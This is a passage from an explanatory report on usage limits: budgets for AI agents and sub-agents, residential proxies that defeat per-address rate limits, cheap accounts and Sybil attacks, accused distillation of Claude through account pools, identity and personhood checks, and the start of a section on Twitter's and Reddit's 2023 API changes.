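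Weekly limits still exist alongside metering, and they have risen as well as fallen. The Geek's *Anthropic удвоила лимиты Claude Code для Pro, Max, Team и Enterprise* reported that Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits in May 2026 after a deal for computing capacity with SpaceX. Anthropic then raised weekly limits by half until 19 August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026), and Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported a permanent increase from 14 September. These limits reflect how much computing capacity the company has available, so they don't reliably show how much agent activity it considers safe.

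### Surprise bills and delayed caps

Under metered billing, the customer pays when an agent runs longer than expected. After Cursor changed its pricing in June 2025, users faced unexpected charges within three weeks. Many had thought "unlimited usage" covered every model, but it covered only Auto, a mode in which Cursor picks the model. Cursor apologised on 4 July and offered refunds. Unclear pricing caused those charges, but a program stuck in a loop can also run up an unexpected bill.

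Default settings can add to the risk. According to a June 2026 copy of Cursor's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), team plans have paid extra usage switched on by default. Unless an administrator sets a limit, agents continue past the included amount and the team pays for the extra usage.

Spending caps help, though some take effect late. Google introduced monthly caps for individual projects on 16 March 2026. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, warn of a delay of about ten minutes, during which the customer pays for any excess. A developer objected in a forum post, *Feature Request*, that an accidental loop could cost thousands of dollars in that time, but did not report an actual bill. Google's limit of $200 per ten minutes should keep the excess to around $200, but some accounts don't have that limit.

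The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes "unbounded consumption" in the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers applications that let users make excessive, uncontrolled use of a model. An attacker can exploit this to slow the service for others or to run up the owner's bill, an attack OWASP calls "denial of wallet". OWASP's recommended defences include rate limits, quotas and timeouts.

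### Limits that operators put on their own agents

An agent runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The program can count anything that passes through it and stop the loop when a count reaches its maximum.

The simplest count is of steps. A maximum of 50 steps ends an endless loop, but it is a poor guide to cost because the history grows. Suppose each step adds 2,000 model tokens to the history and the agent sends all of it to the model every time. After *n* steps, the model has read

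2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 model tokens.

That is about 2.6 million after 50 steps and 10.1 million after 100, so doubling the maximum number of steps roughly quadruples the amount of text read. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper but doesn't stop this growth.

A budget in model tokens or dollars controls the cost directly, but it doesn't control what the agent does to other systems, since a step that costs a tenth of a cent may send an email or delete a folder. To limit such actions, the operator needs a cap on tool calls, the actions an agent takes through other software, preferably with a lower cap for the risky ones. Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* announced that in June 2025 the company had lifted all limits on tool calls per request at the same time as it began to meter model use. This is reasonable if the concern is the cost of the model, but less so if the concern is the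 effect of the agent's actions.

A provider's spending cap covers only what that provider bills. Torii, a software company, points out that Google can cap a team's Gemini project without knowing what the team spends on Claude. An agent that uses both therefore has two separate budgets unless its operator adds them up.

### Ten sub-agents, with separate budgets or a shared one

Many agents can start sub-agents, which are more copies of a model, each working on part of a task. If every new agent gets its own budget, starting one raises the total that the group may use, just as opening another free account would.

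If an operator limits each agent to 200,000 model tokens and a parent agent starts ten sub-agents, the group can use 2.2 million tokens, eleven times what the operator might have intended. If each sub-agent then starts ten more, the 111 agents can use 22.2 million. A cap on sub-agents has to cover the whole tree, because a limit of ten per agent still lets the number multiply at each level.

Separate budgets can also leave some sub-agents short of tokens while others have tokens left over. Suppose eight of the ten sub-agents need 100,000 model tokens each and the other two need 500,000 each, for a total of 1.8 million. If each gets 200,000, the eight finish, but the other two run out partway after using 400,000 between them on incomplete work. A shared budget of 2 million would let all ten finish.

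But a shared budget lets one faulty sub-agent use it all. If the first sub-agent gets stuck in a loop and the others have to wait for it, it can use all 2 million before they start. With separate budgets, it would waste only 200,000.

An operator can combine the two, with a shared budget of 2 million and a maximum of 600,000 per sub-agent. Both large tasks then fit, and a stuck agent wastes at most 600,000. Anthropic lets customers do much the same with workspaces, which are divisions of an account. Each workspace can have its own limit, and these limits may add up to more than the organisation's limit, which always applies.

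Sub-agents that check a shared budget at the same moment can overspend it, just as simultaneous requests can exceed a rate limit spread over many servers. Reserving the most each request could use, in a single atomic operation, prevents this, but part of the budget is unavailable while the agents wait for answers, as it is for Bedrock's customers.

### Telling an agent what it has left

An agent can plan around a budget only if it knows how much remains. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) by giving web-search agents a fixed number of searches and page visits to answer hard questions. Raising the limit alone did little to help ordinary agents, which often stopped well before reaching it.

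The researchers then added a short note of the remaining allowance to what the agent read at each step. Agents with the note were as accurate as ordinary ones but made about 40% fewer searches and cost roughly 30% less. A fuller system, which also used the remaining allowance to decide whether to pursue a lead or drop it, scored about 25% on a set of difficult questions, against about 13% for an ordinary agent using the same model. Knowing the budget can't explain all of this larger gain, because the fuller system also planned and checked its answers differently.

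These were search tasks, in which an agent can usually give some answer whenever it stops. The same note may not help an agent that is halfway through rewriting a program. An agent that knows its budget may still exceed it, so the operator also needs a hard limit.

### What happens at the limit

The right response to a refusal depends on its cause. Anthropic returns code 429 both to a customer who has sent too many requests this minute and to one who has reached the monthly cap for its tier. The first can try again shortly, but the second may have to wait until the first day of the next month. The refusal for reaching the monthly cap includes a more specific error code but no retry time. A simple agent may not check the cause, and if it treats every 429 as temporary, it could keep retrying for weeks.

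OpenAI advises customers not to retry requests that fail because of quota or billing errors. For temporary limits, it recommends backoff with a random delay and a maximum on both the number of attempts and the total time. It also warns that retries multiply when both the customer's program and OpenAI's software library make them. Failed requests count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit, so retries can keep the customer over it.

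Some services switch users who reach their limit to a cheaper model instead of cutting them off. Copilot did this for users who had run out of premium requests, until it moved to metered billing. The agent could keep working, though perhaps less well, and an operator who hadn't noticed the switch might blame the task for any poorer results.

A limit can also take effect in the middle of an answer. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* explains that on one of Bedrock's interfaces, the model stops writing when the customer's output quota runs out, and AWS returns the incomplete text with a code giving the reason. A program that ignores the code may save a partial file as if it were complete. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* instead describes a cap that blocks new requests but lets those in progress finish, and the customer pays for them.

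A cap can leave a task unfinished even when every answer is complete. An agent that has to refund 100 customers may reach its limit after 40. If it starts again the next day without a record of what it did, it may refund those 40 twice. Operators can guard against this by having the agent log each refund immediately and by reserving a small part of the budget for the agent to finish its current step and report where it stopped.

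## Why do limits per IP address fail against residential proxies?

Unlike an AI provider, a public website often has no account to count requests against, only the visitor's IP address. Customers can rent millions of household addresses through residential proxies. A proxy is a computer that passes on somebody else's traffic, and when it is in a home, the website receives the household's address instead of the customer's.

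If a crawler's operator sends one request an hour through each of 100,000 household addresses, the website receives about 28 requests a second, or 2.4 million a day. A limit of 60 requests a minute per address would not block any of them, because it allows each address 3,600 requests an hour. To hold the whole crawl to one request a second, the site would have to limit each address to one request about every 28 hours, which would make the site unusable for ordinary readers too.

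### How homes become proxies

Some people knowingly join residential proxy networks such as Honeygain, which pays users to let others send traffic through their connections. Other people install a free app without realising what it does. Sundvall and Brunsdon (2026), of the security company Infoblox, describe how proxy companies offer developers ready-made code, called a software development kit (SDK), to build into free VPNs, streaming apps and PDF viewers. The developer earns a little from each installation, and the user's device starts to relay traffic.

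Malware is another source. A botnet is a network of infected devices under one operator's control. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the operators of Aisuru, a botnet of at least 700,000 routers, cameras and similar devices, had begun renting it to proxy services. A botnet's operator can also install a proxy company's SDK on an infected device and collect the commission, so a consent screen in the SDK is weak evidence that the device's owner agreed.

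Mi, Feng and colleagues explain in *Resident Evil* (2019) that the customer sends each request to a gateway run by the proxy company. The gateway forwards it to a household device, which contacts the website and returns the answer. The gateway can switch to another household after every request, or keep the same one for a set time and switch when that device goes offline.

Proxy companies mostly charge for data, not for addresses. Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2026*, an annual survey by a review site that earns money from affiliate links, puts the median price at $3 a gigabyte for a customer who buys 50 gigabytes. If the text of a page takes 50 kilobytes, $150 buys enough data for a million pages.

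The crawler pays only for data, about 0.015 cents a page, whether it uses ten addresses or a million. Extra addresses are therefore free, like the names that crawlers choose for themselves, so a limit per address doesn't raise the crawler's costs.

### How many addresses there are

Mi and colleagues carried out the first large study in 2017. They bought access to five services and sent 62 million requests through them to their own web servers, labelling each request so they could match it to the address it came from. They recorded 6.18 million addresses at 52,905 internet providers and judged 95% to be residential. Only 2.2% of the addresses were on any of the blacklists they checked.

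Blacklists were also far too slow. About 90% of the addresses relayed traffic for less than 15 minutes. When the researchers saw an address before it was blacklisted, the listing came 22 days later on average, and by then the address might belong to a different household.

*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) reports a similar exercise that found 2.12 million addresses across two services. Fewer than 12% of them were in the datasets from earlier studies, so a list built from those datasets would have missed most of them.

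Proxyway tested 13 proxy companies in spring 2026. It sent 3.6 million requests through each company's worldwide pool over three weeks. The best result was 3.24 million different addresses, which means nine in ten of that company's requests came from a new address. The crawler in the example above, at 28 requests a second, could run for 32 hours on that many addresses without reusing one. The companies knew about the test in advance, so these may be their best results.

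Spur, a company that tracks proxies, counted 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Oxylabs and Bright Data, two of the largest proxy companies, disputed Spur's figures for their own networks. Counts of addresses also overstate the number of devices, because internet providers often give a household a new address. This turnover still helps a crawler get around a limit per address, because each new address has its own limit.

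GreyNoise, a security company that runs sensors across the internet, saw 78% of residential addresses at most twice in 90 days. Its sensors record scanning and probing rather than web crawling, and some of that traffic comes from infected home computers that nobody has rented out, so the figure is better evidence of how briefly home addresses appear than of what crawlers do.

### Google's action against IPIDEA

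On 28 January 2026, Google announced a move against IPIDEA, a Chinese company behind at least ten proxy brands. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google had used legal action to take down dozens of domains used to control devices and route traffic. Google also set Android's built-in protection to remove apps that contained IPIDEA's SDKs. *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* (Dubois, 2026) cites an estimate in the Wall Street Journal that the network would lose more than nine million devices.

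According to GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army*, IPIDEA lost 40% of its nodes, but operators replaced them within weeks. One reason is that proxy brands share devices. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* found about nine in ten of IPIDEA's addresses in other proxy companies' pools too. Closing one seller therefore takes few addresses off the market unless the proxy software also comes off the devices.

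Google acted again on 2 July, against NetNut, whose network it estimated at 2 million devices or more. Its announcement, *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), reports that proxy operators who lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors. Google concluded that it would have to act against several connected networks together.

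Sundvall and Brunsdon looked for an effect on use by counting how often devices on their customers' networks looked up the domains of proxy services. The monthly total rose from nearly 400 billion in January 2025 to over 500 billion in April 2026, with no drop after the action against IPIDEA. Lookups are only a rough guide to how much traffic the proxies carry. GreyNoise, IPinfo and Infoblox also sell defences, so they gain if the problem looks persistent. But Google had a strong incentive to present its own action as a success, and it describes the same recovery.

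Proxyway found that prices for residential proxies fell by up to 75% between 2023 and 2025, then levelled off in early 2026 as large companies withdrew discounts. Google's measures may have contributed to the levelling off, since Proxyway reports that devices have become harder to recruit. Demand from AI companies, now NetNut's largest group of customers, may also have contributed. Sellers supplied by botnets still often charged under 50 cents a gigabyte, and as little as 15 cents. At 15 cents, the million pages cost $7.50. Proxyway collected its data before the action against NetNut.

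### What website operators saw

SourceHut, a code-hosting site, faced a crawl much like the one in the example, which its founder, Drew DeVault, described in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025). The requests came from tens of thousands of mostly residential addresses, and each address made no more than one request in any period that SourceHut measured. The crawlers posed as ordinary browsers. They fetched every page of every project's history, including pages that show who last changed each line of a file, which take a lot of computation to produce. DeVault wrote that dealing with the crawlers took 20% to 100% of his time in any given week.

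The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that bandwidth for downloads of images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia caches around the world, while bots also read obscure ones, which have to come from its main data centres. The figures cover all bots and don't show how many used residential proxies.

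KrebsOnSecurity cites a LibreNews report that AI companies' bots account for as much as 97% of traffic at some open-source projects, though that figure is not typical.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for a crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and whose robots.txt files barred all crawlers. When it asked Perplexity's service about these sites, the service gave details of their contents. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a program posing as Chrome on a Mac sent requests instead, changing its IP addresses and networks. According to Cloudflare, this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across many sites.

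Perplexity replied that its software fetches a page because a user has asked a question, which it considers different from crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's, and that it sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity's service obtained pages whose owners had barred crawlers, but weaker evidence that Perplexity was responsible for all of the disguised requests, since a website can't see which customer of a shared browser service sent each one. Cloudflare also didn't say that the IP addresses were residential.

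### Counting by network or by fingerprint

A website can count requests per block of addresses instead of per single address. Internet providers and hosting companies hold addresses in blocks, and one common size, a /16, contains 65,536 addresses. Counting by block works well against a crawler that rents all its servers from one hosting company, because their addresses usually fall in a few blocks.

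Household addresses are much more scattered. Mi and colleagues found the ones they studied in 28,035 /16 blocks. If the 100,000 addresses in the example were spread evenly across that many blocks, each block would send fewer than four requests an hour. Agents' requests can be similarly scattered. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) saw two cloud-based agents reach their test sites through 35 and 34 separate networks.

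Limiting requests per internet provider would catch more of the crawl than limiting them per address. Turk Telekom had the most addresses of any provider in Mi and colleagues' data, with 5.7%. That share of the example crawl would be 95 requests a minute, enough to exceed a limit of 60 a minute for the whole company. But such a limit would also cut off millions of Turk Telekom customers who had nothing to do with the crawl.

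A website can instead block addresses that a detection service has labelled as proxies. Proxyway checked 20,000 addresses from each company against IPinfo's database, which labelled between 17% and 56% of them as residential proxies. Blocking those would stop part of a crawl, although the gateway can try again through another household. It would also shut out the people who use those addresses at home, many of whom don't know that a television box or a free app is relaying traffic.

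A site can also count requests by fingerprint instead of by address. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first lists the encryption methods it supports, and the server can condense this list into a short code, the fingerprint. A simple crawler may produce the same unusual code from all 100,000 addresses. The site can then count its requests together, so the extra addresses don't let the crawler make more requests.

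Limiting requests by connection fingerprint fails when the crawler drives a real browser. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running on a user's own computer often had the same fingerprint as ordinary Chrome. A limit on that fingerprint would put the agents and a large share of human visitors under one allowance. Details such as fonts and screen size separate browsers more finely, but a program can change what it reports, and the same details let websites track people who would rather stay anonymous.

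Large sites combine many such signals, with partial success. In Proxyway's tests on Amazon, Google and Instagram, a median of 74% of requests succeeded, compared with 99% on a page that blocked nobody. The test program, not the proxies, may account for part of the difference. If a failed request uses as much data as a successful one, a failure rate of 26% raises the cost of each page by about a third, from 0.015 to 0.02 cents. An increase that small is unlikely to deter anyone who values the pages.

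### Shared addresses and IPv6

Tighter limits per address most affect people who share one. IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so offices, universities and mobile networks put many users behind each. If 500 phones share an address and each page takes 30 requests to load, a limit of 60 requests a minute lets the 500 users open only two pages a minute between them. Their combined traffic looks like one very busy visitor, while the crawler sends only a few requests from each of its 100,000 addresses.

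The newer version, IPv6, has enough addresses for every device, but it creates the opposite problem because a household normally receives at least a /64, a block of 2<sup>64</sup> (about 18 billion billion) addresses. One computer can use a new address for every request without renting any, so a limit per single IPv6 address is ineffective.

Sites usually respond by treating a whole /64 as one identity. This is still inexact, because some providers give each customer a /56, which contains 256 /64s. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute for each /64, such a customer could make 15,360 a minute. If the site counts by /56 instead, it may put 256 customers under one allowance when their provider gives each of them only a /64.

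Counting requests by IPv6 block separates one household from the next, which counting by IPv4 address often can't do. This doesn't help against residential proxies, because each request comes from a different household. Most of these proxies still use IPv4 anyway. Proxyway found that IPv6 made up at most a quarter of the pools.

### Capping an expensive page

A website can also limit the total number of requests that take a lot of server work, regardless of who sends them. A code-hosting site might allow five requests a second for line-by-line histories, from all visitors combined. Using more addresses doesn't raise that limit, so the servers stay up and the rest of the site keeps working.

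But the cap doesn't determine who gets the five places. If people send one request a second, the crawler sends 28, and the server picks at random, only 5 in 29 requests succeed, so people are refused more than four times out of five. The crawler can come back at night for the pages it missed, but a programmer who needs the history now can't wait. Caching helps with pages that many visitors want, but it helps less with a crawl that requests millions of different pages once each.

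The site can protect its regular users by reserving some of its capacity for people who log in. A crawler with 100,000 addresses and no account then competes only for the rest.

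## Do per-account quotas hold when accounts are cheap?

When a website makes visitors log in, it can count requests by account. A crawler's operator then has to open more accounts to get around the quota, because renting more household IP addresses doesn't help. How well the quota holds depends on how many accounts one person can get and what they cost.

### Why one party can pose as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is the standard analysis of the problem and gave it its name. It covers peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central operator. Such a system might keep copies of a file on five computers so that no single owner can destroy it. The protection fails if the five are really one computer under five names.

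Without a trusted authority to certify identities, participants can check a newcomer only by testing it directly or by relying on others who vouch for it. Douceur proved that each method has two weaknesses.

A direct test of whether accounts belong to separate computers has to require something that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one normally takes. The number of accounts someone can hold then depends on their computing power. If the weakest honest computer can pass the test once, an attacker with 100 times its power can pass 100 times. All accounts must also be tested simultaneously, or an attacker could use the same computer to pass for any number of accounts, one after another.

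Vouching is no safer, because if ten members' word is enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with ten identities can admit as many more as they like. Members also all have to run their tests on newcomers at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker with one weak computer can pass the test under a different name with each group of ten and gain 100 identities in a system of 1,000 honest members.

A company that runs a website is a sort of central authority, since it issues the accounts. But unless it checks who is registering, it has no more information about its users than the computers in Douceur's model have about each other. It also admits newcomers one at a time, a case in which Douceur found no limit on the number of identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered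 no method for ensuring this.

### What an account adds to the cost of an action

An account that costs *p*, allows *L* actions a day and lasts *D* days before the service bans it adds

*p* / (*L* × *D*)

to the cost of each action. A ten-cent account that allows 100 actions a day for five days adds $0.0002, or a fiftieth of a cent. At that rate, a million actions take 2,000 accounts, which cost $200.

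Banning the account after 20 actions instead of 500 would raise this surcharge to half a cent. The service can also make accounts more expensive to open, usually by asking for a phone number.

Most large platforms verify a new user by texting a code to their phone. Sellers get round this by receiving the code on racks of SIM cards and passing it to the buyer for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, introduced an index of these fees, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). The paper behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The average prices in the table are for the year to July 2025, and the last column assumes 500 actions per account.

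| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Added cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 0.99 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 0.65 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.05 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.02 cents |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.02 cents |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification to buy one. Those prices protect a platform only if it requires local numbers, because otherwise buyers can use numbers from the cheapest country it accepts.

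Prices also differ by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another's election without users noticing where it was registered.

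These are advertised prices for one text message, according to COTSI's *Methodology*, so a working account costs more. The code may also not work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. The difference was largely between virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise, and numbers from physical SIM cards. At a 21% success rate, a buyer who paid 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, would spend $1.24 per verified account. That is still only a quarter of a cent per action. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

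COTSI lists verifications for platforms including OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. An account with an AI company usually also needs a means of payment, and the company charges for use, so a phone number is a small part of the cost.

### The accounts used to copy Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not permit these companies to distill Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

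Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The MiniMax traffic concentrated on programming and tool use, and the Moonshot traffic also covered computer vision and computer control. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material for a model that reasons step by step.

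The companies bought access from resellers, which spread requests across large pools of accounts, both on Anthropic's own API and through cloud companies that offer Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized requests and shared payment methods, which Anthropic took as a sign of load balancing.

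Each account made about 670 exchanges on average. Anthropic gives no dates for the campaigns, but over a month this would be about 22 a day, which an ordinary user might make. A per-account limit strict enough to stop such a campaign would therefore stop most customers too. The operators probably used many accounts as much to avoid detection and survive bans as to get around rate limits.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, technical details attached to requests, and reports from unnamed partners that saw the same behaviour on their own systems. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic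 to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders could check very little of this. MiniMax's plans and the Moonshot profiles are public, but Anthropic published no logs, addresses or account lists to compare with them. The one prompt it published is an approximation. Its post includes no reply from the accused companies, and Fortune (2026) reported the figures as Anthropic's allegations. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the case to argue for restrictions on selling chips to China, so it had reasons to present the copying as extensive.

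Some support came in September 2026, when the U.S. National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named the same three companies and three others, and described copying from GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. They may have relied partly on the AI companies' own evidence. They also say the copiers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A flat-rate subscription can include far more use than its price would buy at API rates, so extra accounts make each action cheaper in this case.

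Two days after the agencies' warning, Anthropic published a longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which makes accusations against at least seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the number of accounts for three of them, so we can roughly compare how thinly each company spread its requests across its accounts.

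| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The last column assumes that every account was active throughout. This is uncertain for Alibaba, because Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the figure of 3,500 accounts alongside both the peak and a three-month total of 151 million exchanges.

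A cap of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected the average Moonshot account. To maintain its peak volume under that cap, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts, 26,500 more than it had. At the American price of 26 cents each, verifying the extra accounts by phone would have cost about $7,000, a small sum for a company that trains large models. The payment details might have been harder to obtain.

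Alibaba's accounts all added the same fixed instruction to their requests, and Exame reports that Anthropic used it to attribute them to a single operation. Using more accounts would not have fixed this weakness. A service that links accounts in this way can in effect count them as one identity. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advice, including use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. An honest customer who leaves a coding agent running overnight could also show both signs.

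Bans and stricter checks do not seem to have kept the companies out for long. In its February post, Anthropic said it had already tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. According to Infobae, Anthropic later attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

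### Quotas on people

Some quotas apply to an identity that is much harder to multiply than an account. Since 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted at most six grant applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. When it announced the cap, the NIH wrote that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Under the same notice, the NIH also rejects applications that AI has substantially written. The cap is easier to enforce because the NIH can count applications without having to recognise AI writing.

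An investigator can't cheaply buy a second identity, because each application names a scientist whom reviewers can look up, and a university or other institution normally submits it. Someone who wants a seventh application has to persuade a colleague to lead it, which uses up one of the colleague's six.

The NIH's cap of six applications a year will restrict an investigator who would otherwise send 40, but it may barely reduce the total number of applications. If AI makes applications so easy to write that people who used to send two a year now send six, the NIH receives three times as many from them and nobody has broken the rule. When it set the cap, the NIH noted that only a small share of applications came from people who averaged more than six a year. The cap therefore probably reduced its workload only slightly at first, and its main use may be to stop such high numbers from becoming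 common.

Amazon set a much looser limit in September 2023, when it restricted authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day, or 1,095 a year. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing and the change would affect very few people, so the cap can't have reduced the number of new books by much at the time. It does stop a program from publishing thousands of titles overnight from one account. Amazon asks for tax and bank details and allows each person one account, so a second account is harder to get than a second social media profile, though a publisher could use a relative's details.

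### Deposits, documents and proof of personhood

A service that can't rely on a profession or a tax number could instead make identities scarce by asking each new user for a deposit, which it would keep if it banned the account for abuse. With a five-dollar deposit, a ten-cent account that makes 500 actions before its ban would cost $5.10, and the surcharge per action would rise from a fiftieth of a cent to just over one cent. Honest users would get their money back. But the service has to hold the deposit for as long as the account can act, for the same reason that Douceur's tests have to be simultaneous. Otherwise someone could reuse one deposit for a long series of accounts.

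A deposit proves only that somebody had the money. If the deposit is five dollars per account, a buyer with $120,000 could hold 24,000 accounts, while a teenager or someone in a poor country might be kept out. Wrongful bans also become more serious, because the user loses money as well as access. The payment may also reveal the user's name to the service.

An identity check relies on the state as the authority. The user typically photographs a passport and their own face, and the service confirms that the two match and that the document is not already attached to another account. The prices of Japanese and Australian phone numbers suggest that such checks can make accounts considerably more expensive, although SIM cards also cost more there. The American agencies also recommend that AI companies use stronger identity checks.

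An identity check excludes people without suitable documents. It also creates a record linking a legal name to everything the account does, and a thief could steal that record or a government could demand it. The check can't stop people from lending or selling an account after they pass. A rule in one country may only shift the trade elsewhere. After Russia banned registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian phone numbers but continued to sell those of other countries.

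Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to a person who has no other account, without revealing who the person is. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, is not enough because one person can solve a hundred of them.

Under one proposal, participants gather in person at many places at the same hour, and each receives one anonymous credential. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once, so this meets Douceur's condition of testing everyone simultaneously. But it excludes people who are ill, working or far away, and the organisers of every gathering must be honest. The Idena project holds its test online instead, giving participants worldwide the same two minutes to solve puzzles written by people. This works only while programs can't solve the puzzles.

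World ID registers each person with a device that scans their iris, turns the scan into a code and checks that nobody has registered the same code before. The person can later prove to a website that they are registered, without revealing which registered person they are, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing anything else.

A biometric system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already registered, so even small error rates matter. If one comparison in a million falsely matches two people, a newcomer to a register of ten million would match ten strangers on average, and the system would wrongly turn that person away. This problem is worse for faces than for irises. Scanning devices are also scarce in many regions, and people may reasonably not want to give a company a measurement of their body that they can never change.

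Even a perfect system proves only that a unique person obtained the credential. That person may since have sold it or given it to an agent. Giving it to an agent need not be a problem for a quota, because if all of a person's agents use the same credential, they share one allowance.

### Signed agent identities

Web Bot Auth lets a website check the name that a crawler or agent gives. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, registers the public one and keeps the private one secret. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website verifies the signature with the public key. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature.

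If an agent signs its requests with a key, the website can count them against one identity even when the agent changes its IP address. Ordinary visitors lose no privacy because they sign nothing, but an agent's user becomes easier to track if nobody else shares their key. Small operators may suffer if websites start to refuse unsigned agents and only a few companies decide whose keys to recognise.

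Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that a valid signature does not prove that a language model is involved, since a simple script can use the same key. The signature also does not show how many agents the operator runs. A key can sign for one agent or a million, and an operator can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second at almost no cost. Douceur made the same distinction in 2002, noting that most research on electronic identities had tried to make them lasting and hard to forge, not to ensure that different identities belonged to different parties.

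Whoever registers the keys could check company records or passports to limit each operator to one key. Websites could then cap requests per key, but the cap could be far too low for operators with many customers. A hobbyist with one agent and a company that runs agents for a million customers would each have one key. If a website allowed each key 60 requests a minute, the hobbyist would have plenty, but the company's customers would get about one request each every 12 days.

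The company could add a customer number to each signed request, so the website could give each customer a separate allowance. The website would then have to rely on the company to ensure that each number belongs to a different person, and the company may have checked only a phone number.

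## What did Reddit's and Twitter's 2023 prices and limits achieve?

In 2023 Twitter and Reddit, a network of discussion forums, began to charge for data that programs could previously fetch for free. Twitter, which became X that July, also capped how many posts each account could read in a day. Both companies complained of abuse by outsiders and were looking for revenue.

### Twitter's API prices

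In early February 2023, Twitter gave developers about a week's notice that it would end free access to its API on 9 February. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9* (2023) reported that a "paid basic tier" would replace it. Twitter did not announce a price, but Computing's *Twitter to ditch free API access* noted that Twitter's existing premium access started at $99 a month. The day before the deadline, Twitter postponed it to 13 February, according to a programmers' forum thread, *Twitter ending free api access*.

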